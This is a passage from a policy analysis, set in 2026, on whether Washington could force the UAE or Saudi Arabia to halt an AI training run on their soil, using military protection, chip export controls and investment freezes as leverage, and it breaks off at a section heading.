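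Data centres were among the early targets. In March Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), reported that drones had "directly struck" two of its sites in the UAE and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water used to fight the fires caused further damage, according to Fortune (2026). *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that six months later the company gave up on recovering data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. In April Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted a Dubai data centre belonging to Oracle, one of the intended operators of Stargate UAE. A video from the Guards threatened the Stargate campus itself, according to Just Security.

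Emirati air defences performed well by military standards, but not well enough to protect data centres. In the first three days they intercepted 645 of the 689 drones they detected, or 94%. That left 44, and a few drones can disable a data centre for months. Defences that keep deaths low in a large city may still fail to protect a computing cluster, which is fixed, fragile and dependent on uninterrupted power and cooling.

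The UAE and Saudi Arabia both fought back quietly. The UAE bombed an Iranian oil refinery on Lavan Island on 8 April, according to press reports it has not confirmed. The Saudi air force secretly struck missile and drone launch sites in Iran and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq.

A ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 17 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum to end the war, but the deal lasted only about three weeks. Michigan Public's *The U.S. and Iran blow past red lines* (2026) recounts that an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow outlet of the Gulf, on 25 June, and that each side's response weakened the deal further. The two governments had also understood the deal's terms differently. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2026), Iran had agreed to make "its best efforts" to keep shipping safe, while Trump expected traffic to return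 to pre-war conditions. On 12 July Iran attacked American facilities across the Gulf and declared the strait closed again. Reuters (2026) reported that the strikes reached Qatar for the first time since April. Trump's executive order had therefore not deterred Iran from attacking Qatar, although the United States was already at war with Iran and did not have to decide separately whether to defend Qatar.

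In early December the war continues, at a lower intensity than in the spring. In late November Arab officials worried that the fighting would intensify again (Ghanem, 2026, *Arab officials fear return to ‘full-scale’ warfare between US and Iran*). By 2 December Trump was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran (Borbon, Nandkeolyar and colleagues, 2026, *Trump rules out Iran deal; Saudi Arabia, Qatar deepen defence ties*). Two days later American forces reported destroying an Iranian sea drone at Hormuz (Pavithran, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *US destroys another Iranian sea drone in Hormuz, CENTCOM says*). Qatar's prime minister, who has been trying to mediate, spoke of occasional stalemate (AP, 2026, *Leaders at Doha Forum voice frustration*).

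The two states now face different dangers. Saudi Arabia is leading a coalition against the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, who fired a wave of drones and missiles at the kingdom in October. A delay in interceptor deliveries could matter to Riyadh within weeks. The UAE suffered most in the spring and mainly fears another round. A senior Emirati official said in November that the country was "braced for the worst", according to AFP's *UAE says hoping for breakthrough yet ‘braced for the worst’* (2026).

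### Two readings of the war

One reading is that the war showed how much both states need the United States. Without American-made air-defence batteries and a steady supply of interceptors, far more missiles would have got through. Both governments have also moved closer to Washington since the fighting began, which they would have had little reason to do if American protection had seemed worthless. The United States and Saudi Arabia finalised a civil nuclear agreement in July, and Trump sent it to Congress in August (Arms Control Association, 2026). The UAE's wartime support probably helped it win looser American export rules.

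The other reading is that the alliance failed to keep the Gulf states safe and made them targets. Iran said it would treat any country that let attackers use its territory as a legitimate target, so American bases drew attacks as well as deterring them. Nakhoul's Reuters analysis, *Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* (2026), reported that Gulf confidence in American protection was "deeply shaken". Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) argues that the United States turned out to have neither the will nor the means to protect its Gulf clients from a war it had started. The June memorandum did not reassure the Gulf states either. Pinfold and Ghuloom (2026), in *Gulf states deserve a deal that delivers regional calm*, argued that it left out some of their main security concerns.

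Both readings are partly right because they concern different parts of the protection. Governments that fired hundreds of interceptors in the war need hundreds more, so American equipment has become more valuable to them. American promises have become less valuable because Washington started the war, which brought missiles down on its partners, and then signed a deal that neglected some of their concerns. In the decision rule, L, the loss the host fears, is probably higher than it was in 2025, at least for interceptors and warning. But r, the chance that the host suffers the loss even if it obeys, has probably risen too. The war alone therefore does not show whether a threat to withdraw protection has become more effective.

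### Would Washington really leave?

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that allies have about each other. Abandonment means that an ally leaves the alliance, changes sides or fails to help when it should. Entrapment means that an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests it does not fully share. Reducing one danger usually increases the other. A state that firmly supports its ally gives the ally more reason to stay but is more likely to follow it into a war. A state fears abandonment more the more it depends on its ally and the vaguer the ally's promises are.

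By those measures, both Gulf governments should fear abandonment and try hard to please Washington, which supports the case for compliance. But they have also experienced something very close to entrapment, since Iran bombarded their cities in retaliation for a campaign that the United States and Israel had begun. A government that fears entrapment tries to stay out of its ally's quarrels. It might resist a halt order that looked like a move in an American rivalry with another power, even if it would accept one meant to stop a danger to everyone.

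Snyder's theory also explains why a protector's threats can fail. If the protector needs the ally for its own reasons, the ally will doubt that the protector would leave. The United States is fighting Iran partly from Gulf territory. If it abandoned Al Dhafra Air Base in the UAE or Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia over an AI training run, it would lose positions it is using in that war, and Iran would gain the most.

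Oil gives Washington another reason to stay. The United States exports more oil than it imports, but Americans still pay prices set on a world market. The closure of Hormuz caused the largest disruption of oil supplies on record, and many observers thought the resulting costs contributed to the Republicans' defeat in November's congressional elections. The US national security strategy of 2025 played down the Middle East, but a CSIS article published shortly before the war argued that American data centres there would bind Washington to the region more tightly than the strategy acknowledged. It is therefore hard to believe that the United States would withdraw completely to punish a Gulf state for disobeying a halt order, at least while the war lasts.

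A withdrawal for other reasons is easier to imagine. The Pentagon put its spending on the war at $48.3 billion by November, and the war is unpopular. Congress or a later president might decide to reduce American forces in the Gulf regardless of what the hosts did. But that possibility gives Washington no leverage, because it raises both p and r in the decision rule and leaves the gap between them about the same.

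Washington could more credibly withhold part of its support. It could slow interceptor deliveries without announcing a break, say that its own forces needed the missiles, and resume shipments once the run stopped. Because Houthi missiles threaten Saudi Arabia, the delay could hurt Riyadh within weeks. It would also be risky for the United States, because Saudi and Emirati batteries help protect Americans stationed nearby. If an Iranian missile killed American soldiers while deliveries were on hold, the president would have to explain the delay. Suspending F-35 deliveries would be safer for Washington but far too slow to stop a run already under way.

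A public announcement that Washington would no longer defend the UAE could do damage before any American aircraft left. Iran might attack and foreign companies might leave within days. If so, the pressure would come fast enough to help enforce a halt order, but the announcement would be hard to reverse. Iran would have seen the rift, and a later statement that protection was restored might not repair the damage. A private warning would avoid this problem, provided the UAE's rulers believed it.

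### Pakistan as a substitute

Saudi Arabia began to guard against abandonment by the United States before the war. A week after the Israeli strike on Doha in September 2025, it signed a mutual defence treaty with nuclear-armed Pakistan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). It had failed to obtain that kind of treaty from the United States.

The treaty did not stop Iran from attacking Saudi Arabia five months later, or the Houthis from doing so in October. Pakistan took the kingdom's side but was also the main mediator between Washington and Tehran, organising the April ceasefire and hosting the talks that followed. It borders Iran and has good reason to avoid a war with it. Riyadh can count on Pakistan for a friendly army and perhaps some nuclear deterrence, but Pakistan probably won't fight Iran whenever Iran fires at Saudi Arabia.

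Pakistan also could not replace what Saudi Arabia would miss first. It does not make Patriot or THAAD interceptors, it has no equivalent of the American satellites that detect missile launches, and many of its own weapons come from China. The treaty would therefore make little difference in the week of a halt order. Over months or years, Pakistani troops and technicians might help Saudi Arabia, which would reduce the long-term harm of losing American protection and may make the Saudi government somewhat more willing to refuse a halt order.

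The UAE has no comparable treaty with Pakistan. Saudi Arabia also signed a defence cooperation agreement with Qatar on 30 November 2026, but Qatar is one of the largest buyers of American arms. If the United States cut off military support to Saudi Arabia, it could press Qatar not to make up for the loss.

### AI investment as insurance

Some analysts think the Gulf states build data centres partly to secure US protection. "AI is the mother of all insurance policies," Steven A. Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations told Semafor shortly before the war. On this view, if Google, Microsoft and OpenAI come to depend on sites in the Gulf, the US government will have to defend the countries that host them. Semafor called the idea untested.

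Phenomenal World makes the same argument more harshly, calling the spending "AI investment qua protection money". It cites the timing of Saudi Arabia's Nvidia licence, which came soon after the kingdom signed its defence agreement with the United States. That is weak evidence, because governments often negotiate arms, chips and investment as one package, and the sequence does not show that one was given in exchange for another. Qatar fits the theory poorly. It had promised large investments in the United States, but it obtained its guarantee only after an attack on its capital, when Washington also needed its help in the Gaza negotiations and the use of its air base.

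The war has tested the theory that AI deals with the United States would help protect the Gulf states, and so far they have not. American ownership did not deter Iran from bombing Amazon's data centres and may have made them more attractive targets. Iran hit the company's Bahrain sites again in July. Just Security concluded that the AI deals had not bound the United States to the Gulf's defence and that both governments were instead dealing with the consequences of an American-led war. Washington might fight harder for a 5-gigawatt campus than for a few ordinary cloud buildings, but the large campuses are not finished, and the Gulf states would have to spend many more billions before that could be tested.

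If Gulf rulers host American compute to keep Washington's protection, as the theory holds, defying Washington over a halt order would defeat their purpose. If the UAE seized Stargate UAE from its American operators, the companies that were supposed to lobby for it would accuse it instead. The motive to comply is therefore strongest at American-run sites. It is weaker at a cluster that Humain owns and runs for Saudi purposes, because American companies would lose less if that cluster were shut down or attacked. The motive will weaken at every site the more the war persuades both governments that hosting data centres does not secure protection.

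## Chip supply: what a cutoff would take away, and how soon

Washington could also threaten to stop the supply of accelerators. That would be easier to carry out than a withdrawal of military protection, because it would not involve pulling out troops or encourage Iran to attack. But chips already delivered would keep working, so the harm from a cutoff depends on how many the host already has, how many it is waiting for, and how long it expects the cutoff to last.

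### From case-by-case licences to the November 2025 approvals

To export a controlled chip, an American company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, unless a rule exempts the sale. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to the UAE and other countries because officials feared that China would get the chips through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025). From then on, exporters needed American approval for every sale of such chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

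This let Washington withhold chips simply by leaving an application unanswered, without having to announce a punishment or defend it in public. In October 2025 the administration approved chip exports to the UAE for Oracle and other American companies but left G42 waiting, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported. G42 maintained that its security measures were good enough for it to house and own the chips.

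G42 and Humain each got approval on 19 November for up to 35,000 Blackwell chips. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says officials were still discussing the security and reporting requirements with both companies that day. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* adds that the Saudi talks covered American oversight of the chips' operation inside the kingdom, and that the agreement was meant to limit the chips to uses approved in advance. If Humain's licence contains such a limit, an unapproved training run would breach it and give Washington legal grounds to object, but Washington would still have no way to switch the chips off.

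Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a system that would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in the UAE in breach of US export rules (TNW, *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*). The system's stated purpose was to catch forbidden users, but a system like that might also help Americans confirm that a training run had stopped.

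The chips arrived slowly. A shipment of Nvidia's advanced chips landed in the UAE on 8 May 2026, more than five months after the November approvals. *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (Essaid, 2026) describes it as the country's first.

### What the July 2026 rule changed

American export law sorts countries into groups that determine how easily companies can sell to them. On 10 July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved the UAE out of groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern over chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and into group A:5, whose members get some of the most favourable terms. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including in the war with Iran. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI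 investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure.

The UAE's new group would on its own have let every company in the country buy chips without a licence, because the bureau applies the licence requirement mainly to countries in three of the D groups. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, therefore names the UAE as still subject to the requirement and exempts a short list of recipients.

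| Recipient in the UAE | Terms for advanced AI chips | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | None |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed | 6 April 2027, unless the bureau gives notice |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No licence needed | None |
| MGX | Licence needed, but the bureau intends to review applications favourably | Not applicable |
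| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies and government contractors | Licence needed | Not applicable |

A sale is exempt only if every end user of the chips is on the list. Aleria, an Emirati company that agreed in March to buy Nvidia systems, is not on it, although it is an affiliate of a group that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, note that approval does not override the separate controls on particular end uses and end users. Those controls include the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist of companies that need a licence for American technology. If the department added G42 to the Entity List, the July exemption would not help the company.

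G42's approval expires on 6 April, 270 days after the rule took effect, according to the published text. Egan and colleagues give the date as 10 April. According to the preamble, if G42 and Core42 fail to "become U.S. companies" by then, they will have to apply to keep their approval. The commerce secretary would have 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The bureau did not define what becoming an American company means, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The binding text does not mention ownership. It ends the approval on 6 April unless the bureau gives notice, so G42 would still depend on American officials to act even after a sale to American owners.

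The rule may also have removed a legal obstacle to seizure. It exempts transfers within the UAE as well as imports, and Emirati government agencies are approved recipients. If the government took chips from an American operator and gave them to a ministry, it would break the operator's contracts, but the transfer would probably not need an American licence.

### How much leverage the rule gave up

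Critics argue that Washington gave up its leverage for little in return. Just Security observed that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments or visible concessions over its relations with China or Russia, although G42 can now buy millions of chips. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE's help over Iran did not prove it could keep a data centre secure (reported in The Jerusalem Post). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants the commerce secretary to testify about the rule (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*). Other Democrats object to the Trump family's business ties with Emirati investors. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary inaccurate and argued that raising the UAE's export status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US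 decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

Washington can take the approvals back, which is a good reply to the critics. The law exempts such rules from public consultation and any waiting period. The bureau put this one into effect the day it announced it, and a rule restoring the licence requirement could take effect just as quickly. G42's approval will also lapse in April if nobody acts. TNW argues that G42 has never secured more than temporary access. The company removed its Huawei equipment and then accepted American monitoring, and its government later supported the United States in the war, but each concession earned a permission that Washington could let expire.

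This reply shows that the leverage still exists but is weaker than it was. Until April, Washington cannot punish G42 just by leaving an application unanswered. It would have to act conspicuously, such as by blacklisting a partner's most important technology company, and the UAE may doubt that Washington would do so during a war in which it needs Emirati help.

After 6 April the United States will again be able to withhold chips from G42 by doing nothing, so a threat to punish a refusal should be easier to believe. But a promise to spare G42 if it obeys may be harder to believe, because the bureau has linked renewal to ownership. G42 could obey a halt order in March and still lose its approval in April because it was an Emirati company. The expiry would not cut off ministries and the armed forces, which would keep their licence-free access. They could not lawfully pass the chips to state-owned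 companies that lack approval, but they could build their own cluster.

Congress could also tighten the rules. Just Security expected scrutiny of the Gulf deals to grow if Congress changed hands, as it did in the November elections. A law restoring licences would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. The administration scrapped the Biden-era chip rule in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the administration no longer planned a general replacement and would make new rules instead, according to Morgan Lewis.

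### What American ownership of G42 would change

G42 has begun to consider the sale that the rule encourages. According to TNW, Bloomberg reported on 4 September that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described no final decision, G42 declined to comment, and no sale has been made public. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own minority stakes in G42.

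If Bloomberg described the talks accurately, they are strong evidence of dependence. Few governments would consider securing a supply contract by selling foreigners control of a company that the president's brother chairs.

American ownership would not guarantee G42's access, because the bureau could remove an American company from the list as quickly as it added one. TNW goes too far in suggesting that such ownership would turn a licence into "a property right" because G42 would no longer have to renew its access. The more important change for a halt order would be who has to obey American law. If G42's clusters belonged to a company incorporated in the United States, its managers would be in much the same position as Anthropic's were in June, and Washington could order them to stop a run. If American investors instead bought most of the shares in an Emirati company, Washington could put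 pressure on the owners, but it would still depend on managers in Abu Dhabi, working under Emirati law, to carry out the order.

Either kind of sale would reduce Washington's leverage, because once G42 had met the condition for renewal, the approaching deadline would no longer put pressure on it. In return, Washington would gain legal authority over the company, which is probably a good exchange if the aim is to stop a run within hours.

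### Saudi Arabia still needs licences

No other Middle Eastern state, including Saudi Arabia and Israel, has the UAE's new status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template if Washington offers comparable terms to other Gulf countries. Saudi Arabia does have a November 2025 partnership agreement that links easier chip exports to new Saudi investment in American technology, as Middle East AI News' *US approves Blackwells for G42, HUMAIN; US-Saudi summit news* reported.

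Washington can still withhold Humain's chips by doing nothing, and this would matter at Humain's present size. The roughly 27,000 chips in its October contract with Nvidia are more than three-quarters of the number that the November 2025 approval allowed. A cutoff this winter would stop much of Humain's planned growth for 2027. But an unnamed American customer would share the loss, because its 50 megawatts of Vera Rubin systems account for about 15,000 of those chips.

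### A month without deliveries, and two years

A cutoff would stop future chip deliveries but would not remove the chips already installed. Suppose the UAE has 400,000 chips installed and is due to receive 500,000 more each year, the annual figure the press reported for the May 2025 deal. The installed figure is an assumption about a later date, since the country has far fewer today. In four weeks, a cutoff would withhold 500,000 × 4/52, or about 38,500 chips, which is less than 10% of the number installed.

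| Length of cutoff | Chips withheld | Chips the UAE would otherwise have had | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 9,600 | 409,600 | 2% |
| 4 weeks | 38,500 | 438,500 | 9% |
| 1 year | 500,000 | 900,000 | 56% |
| 2 years | 1,000,000 | 1,400,000 | 71% |

The original 400,000 chips keep running in every row, so a cutoff could not stop a training run on them, even one with a year left.

A host might still obey because of what it expected to lose later. Rulers who believed they would lose a million chips over two years by refusing might stop a run immediately. If they expected Washington to relent after a month, they would be weighing the run against a short delay in chips they would probably still receive. The threat's effect therefore depends heavily on how long rulers expect a cutoff to last, and Washington cannot prove in advance how long it would keep one in place.

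The UAE has some reason to expect a cutoff to be short. Under the reported terms of the 2025 deal, only a fifth of the chips were for G42. Of the 38,500 chips that a full cutoff would withhold in four weeks, about 30,800 would have gone to American companies, which would lobby for deliveries to resume. Washington could avoid that lobbying by cutting off G42 alone, but it would then withhold only about 7,700 chips every four weeks.

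### Keeping the installed chips running

Over a longer period, the installed chips would need spare parts, repairs and software updates. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, an older type of chip. Faults in the chips or their main memory caused 220 of them. At the same rate, 400,000 chips would have about 2,800 such faults in four weeks.

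Even if every fault destroyed a chip and the operator had no spares, the operator would lose only 0.7% of its chips in those four weeks, about 9% in a year and 17% in two. The real losses would be lower because technicians can fix many faults with a restart or a repair, though newer chips may fail at a different rate. An operator could also take parts from broken machines or move a training run onto chips used for less important work. But pumps and network equipment can fail too, and a shortage of one small part might idle a whole rack.

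Losing software support would take even longer to cause trouble, because Nvidia's drivers and programming tools are already on the machines and would keep working. Without updates, bugs and security holes would go unfixed, and the operator might find it hard to run newer models. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), Nvidia denied that its chips have a kill switch. If that is right, Commerce could not simply tell the company to turn them off.

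The departure of American engineers would matter sooner than a lack of parts, especially at Stargate UAE, which has American operators. The UAE is also more exposed than Saudi Arabia to a wider loss of foreign staff. Just Security cites an estimate that only around 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia.

A host that wanted to compete with the leading AI developers would suffer most as its chips aged. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI clusters had doubled every nine months since 2019. If that pace continued, a cluster that matched the leaders on the day of a cutoff would have 93% of their performance four weeks later but only 16% after two years. A host that mostly ran finished models for its ministries and companies could use old chips for much longer. It would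 have less to fear from a cutoff, but it would also be less likely to have a dangerous training run that Washington wanted to stop.

### Does the leverage shrink as the stock grows?

Each delivery adds to the stock of chips that a cutoff cannot take away, which shifts power toward the buyer. Raymond Vernon described a similar shift, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), his book on American multinational companies. A government that wants a foreign company to dig a copper mine has to offer generous terms, because the company can invest elsewhere. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it. The government then needs the company less and can raise the company's taxes, demand a share of the business or take over the mine.

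Saudi Arabia has itself taken over an American-owned company operating on its soil. Aramco, which found and developed the kingdom's oil, once belonged to American oil companies. The Saudi government acquired a quarter of Aramco's interests in 1973, raised its share to 60% in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980. It paid the American companies and kept them on as customers and contractors, and the United States continued to protect the kingdom.

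The bargain over chips begins differently, because the Gulf states put in much of their own money first. Abu Dhabi's finished buildings have room for far more chips than G42's November 2025 approval covered, and an empty data centre earns nothing. The UAE is therefore most exposed to a cutoff after it finishes the buildings and before it fills them, which is roughly where it is now. As the chips arrive, the host's bargaining position strengthens, as Vernon's logic predicts. The host gains valuable chips it could seize if an American company owns the site, or needs the next shipment less if G42 or Humain owns it.

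One objection is that chips go out of date much faster than copper mines, so each new generation gives the host another reason to stay on good terms with Washington. Stephen Kobrin found some support for this kind of argument in *Testing the Bargaining Hypothesis in the Manufacturing Sector in Developing Countries* (1987). American manufacturers' bargains with host governments did not decay over time as mining and oil companies' bargains had.

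As a rough test, the table extends the earlier example, in which the UAE starts with 400,000 chips and receives 500,000 a year. It compares a year's deliveries with the compute already installed, first assuming chips never improve and then assuming each year's chips are 40% more powerful than the previous year's.

| At the start of | Next year's deliveries as a share of installed compute, if chips do not improve | The same share, if chips improve by 40% a year |
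|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 125% | 125% |
| Year 2 | 56% | 78% |
| Year 3 | 36% | 61% |
| Year 5 | 21% | 49% |

Better chips slow the decline and preserve part of Washington's leverage, but they do not restore what it had at the start. Without improvement, the share keeps falling towards zero. If chips improve by 40% a year, it levels off at 40%, and if they doubled in power every year, it would level off at 100%. Even at the 40% level, a four-week cutoff would withhold compute equal to only about 3% of what the host already had. The example leaves out the retirement of old chips, which would raise these shares, and purchases of Chinese chips, which would weaken the threat.

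The United States can threaten to withhold the most chips, relative to what the host already has, while the Gulf data centres are small and there is little in them to halt. By the time a cluster is large enough to worry American officials, the host will have much of the compute it wanted, so the threat will carry less weight.

Washington could slow this shift by approving chips in small batches, as it still can for Humain, or by letting only American companies own the chips. The July rule instead gives G42 an incentive to buy quickly. Until 6 April the company can buy as many chips as Nvidia will sell it without a licence, and it would keep any that had arrived before its approval expired. Until then, its purchases are limited by money, Nvidia's production and space in finished buildings.

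## Investment ties: which side could hurt the other

American law can reach money the Gulf states have already invested in the United States, whereas Washington cannot recall chips it has already delivered. The Gulf states still control the money they have only promised. How badly each side could hurt the other therefore depends on how much of the money has arrived, and for the UAE the official figures differ by a factor of almost thirty.

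### A trillion dollars or $35 billion

The Bureau of Industry and Security valued Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion in its July 2026 chip rule, published in the Federal Register. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs uses the same figure. But SelectUSA (2026), an investment-promotion office in the same Commerce Department as the bureau, puts the stock at $35.3 billion at the end of 2024. The $38 billion cited in 2025 commentary is probably an older number from the same series, which reached $38.28 billion in 2022 and then fell.

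The smaller figure uses the standard definition of direct investment, which is ownership of at least 10% of the voting shares of an American business. SelectUSA credits the investment to the country of the ultimate owner, so an Emirati fund's investment through a Luxembourg subsidiary still counts as Emirati. Foreign direct investment in the United States totaled $5.86 trillion at the end of 2025, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026). The UAE's recorded share of that total is about 0.6%, whereas a trillion dollars would be 17%.

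The larger figure probably counts everything Emiratis own in the United States, including small holdings of company shares and government bonds. The U.S. Treasury counted $333 billion of American securities held by Emiratis in June 2025. Adding direct investment gives roughly $370 billion, still far short of a trillion. Some of the rest may well be recorded under other countries. The notes to the U.S. Treasury's *Major Foreign Holders of Treasury Securities* warn that the data may not attribute securities in overseas accounts to their actual owners, and the Cayman Islands alone are recorded as holding nearly $3.2 trillion in American securities.

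Sovereign wealth fund figures also suggest that the recorded total is too low. Outside estimates put the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the largest Emirati fund, at around $1 trillion, and it aims to keep 45% to 60% of its portfolio in North America. Those North American holdings alone would exceed the recorded total. However, a fund's size is a poor guide to its American holdings. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund manages over $900 billion but keeps about four-fifths of it at home.

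| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Investment pledged to the United States | $1.4 trillion over ten years | Up to $1 trillion |
| American securities held, June 2025 | $333 billion | $361 billion |
| Company shares within that total | $231 billion | $215 billion |
| Treasury securities held, September 2026 | $108.1 billion | $135.9 billion |

The details of the Saudi pledge come from Phenomenal World, and the latest Treasury holdings come from Arab News' *Saudi and UAE holdings of US Treasuries fall in September* (2026).

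The pledges are the least reliable figures here. The Emirati pledge works out to $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual output. In May 2026, The National (2026) cited a business council's count of more than $100 billion in investments and deals announced in the year since Trump's visit. That count includes Emirati purchases from American industries, and announced investments can take years to be paid out, so it doesn't show that the UAE is investing at close to the pledged pace.

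### What Washington could freeze

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block foreign property under American jurisdiction after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The owner keeps title to the property but cannot sell it, move it or collect income from it. This makes blocking useful for coercion, because the president can offer to release the property in return for compliance.

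President Carter first used the act against a foreign state in November 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. He froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets within hours of hearing that Iran planned to withdraw its deposits. The hostages came home fourteen months later, after bargaining that ended in an agreement to release much of the money.

The United States could also cut off dollar payments. Gulf banks settle these through accounts at American banks, which the Treasury can order closed. Gulf states sell oil in dollars and buy most of their food and machinery abroad, so losing those accounts would disrupt ordinary trade within days.

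Either measure would also threaten the two currencies. Saudi Arabia has held the riyal at 3.75 to the dollar since 1986, and the UAE has held the dirham at about 3.67 since 1997. The central banks keep these rates by selling dollars to anyone who wants them. If Washington froze their reserves, companies and foreign workers would rush to convert their savings into dollars while the official rate lasted, and the central banks would have to devalue or restrict withdrawals. Unlike a chip cutoff, a run on the currency could hurt a host before a halt order's deadline, even in peacetime.

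The freeze of Russia's reserves shows how quickly the United States and its allies can block a state's assets. On Saturday 26 February 2022, two days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they announced that they would stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves. American restrictions were in force on Monday. The allies froze about $300 billion, roughly half of the reserves. The rouble lost over a quarter of its value at one point that day, and the central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20%. But by April capital controls and energy revenue had restored the rouble's value, and Russia continued the war.

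The Gulf states would be easier to hurt than Russia was. Russia had let its currency float and had sold most of its Treasury securities in 2018. Neither Gulf government has prepared in that way, and both held slightly more Treasuries in September 2026 than a year earlier. The United States relied on Europe to immobilise most of the Russian money, which sat mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian securities depository. It could block Gulf dollar assets in New York without help, but it would still need Europe to keep the Gulf states from using their money elsewhere.

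Such a freeze would make other investors trust the United States less. Since 2022 central banks have bought gold at about twice their earlier pace, although the dollar's share of world reserves has slipped only a little. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Saudi Arabia had privately hinted it might sell European bonds if the G7 countries confiscated Russia's frozen assets, which the Saudi finance ministry denied. Freezing a partner's reserves would cause more alarm than freezing Russia's, because Russia had invaded a neighbour, whereas the host would have refused an order about machines on its own soil. Kuwait owns $495 billion of American securities and Singapore $1.1 trillion, and both would have to consider what Washington might demand of them.

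### The Saudi threat of 2016

In April 2016 the New York Times reported that the Saudi foreign minister, Adel al-Jubeir, had told American lawmakers the kingdom might sell up to $750 billion of Treasury securities and other American assets if Congress passed a bill letting families of people killed on September 11 sue the Saudi government. Such lawsuits could have led courts to freeze Saudi property. Jubeir later denied making a threat and described the message as a warning about investor confidence.

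Congress passed the bill anyway. President Obama vetoed it in September, and five days later both chambers overrode the veto, by 97 to 1 in the Senate and 348 to 77 in the House. No large sell-off followed. The Treasury had already disclosed that the kingdom held only about $117 billion of Treasury securities. Those holdings fell that year, but low oil prices were draining the kingdom's reserves in any case. By September 2018 the holdings had risen to $176.1 billion, according to the Treasury data in Stock Alarm's *Saudi Arabia Treasury Holdings*. The kingdom was more careful with new business. Its energy minister cited the risk of lawsuits as a reason to be wary of listing Aramco in New York, and the company listed in Riyadh in 2019.

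Selling Treasury securities would give the two states little leverage today as well. Together they own about 2.6% of foreign-held Treasuries. A sale would lower the price of the securities they were selling, and they would receive dollars, which their currency pegs oblige them to keep. A government that announced a sale might also provoke the freeze it feared, as Iran did in 1979.

The 2016 episode is only partly reassuring about American resolve. Congress ignored the threat because the bill was extremely popular. The president, whose office would have to enforce a halt order, sided with Saudi Arabia on the bill, mainly because he feared that other countries would allow similar suits against Americans.

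### Gulf money in American AI

Gulf states would do more damage by withholding new investment than by selling the bonds they hold, and American AI companies would be hurt first. MGX helped fund OpenAI in 2024 and later Elon Musk's xAI, and it joined a $40 billion deal to buy the American developer Aligned Data Centers. According to Phenomenal World, Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, took over a large stake in Anthropic from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has reportedly sought $50 billion or more from Gulf wealth funds since early 2026.

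Gulf investors hold minority stakes and cannot simply ask for their money back. They could sell only if they found buyers, and Washington could freeze the stakes. Their influence comes from the money they could provide or withhold in the next funding round. OpenAI would be in an especially awkward position because it has taken Emirati money and is due to help operate Stargate UAE. It might have to shut down a run there on Washington's orders while hoping for another investment from Abu Dhabi.

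American companies could also lose business in the Gulf. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, lists a $5.3 billion Amazon cloud deal in Saudi Arabia and a $10 billion joint investment by Google Cloud and the Public Investment Fund. The UAE Embassy's *UAE Remains Top US Export Market in Middle East* (2026) puts American exports to the UAE at $31.4 billion in 2025. That is under 2% of all American exports, and the national economy could easily absorb such losses. But they would fall on a few companies with ready access to the president, and those companies would have strong reasons to ask for a short or mild punishment.

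### The president's business partner

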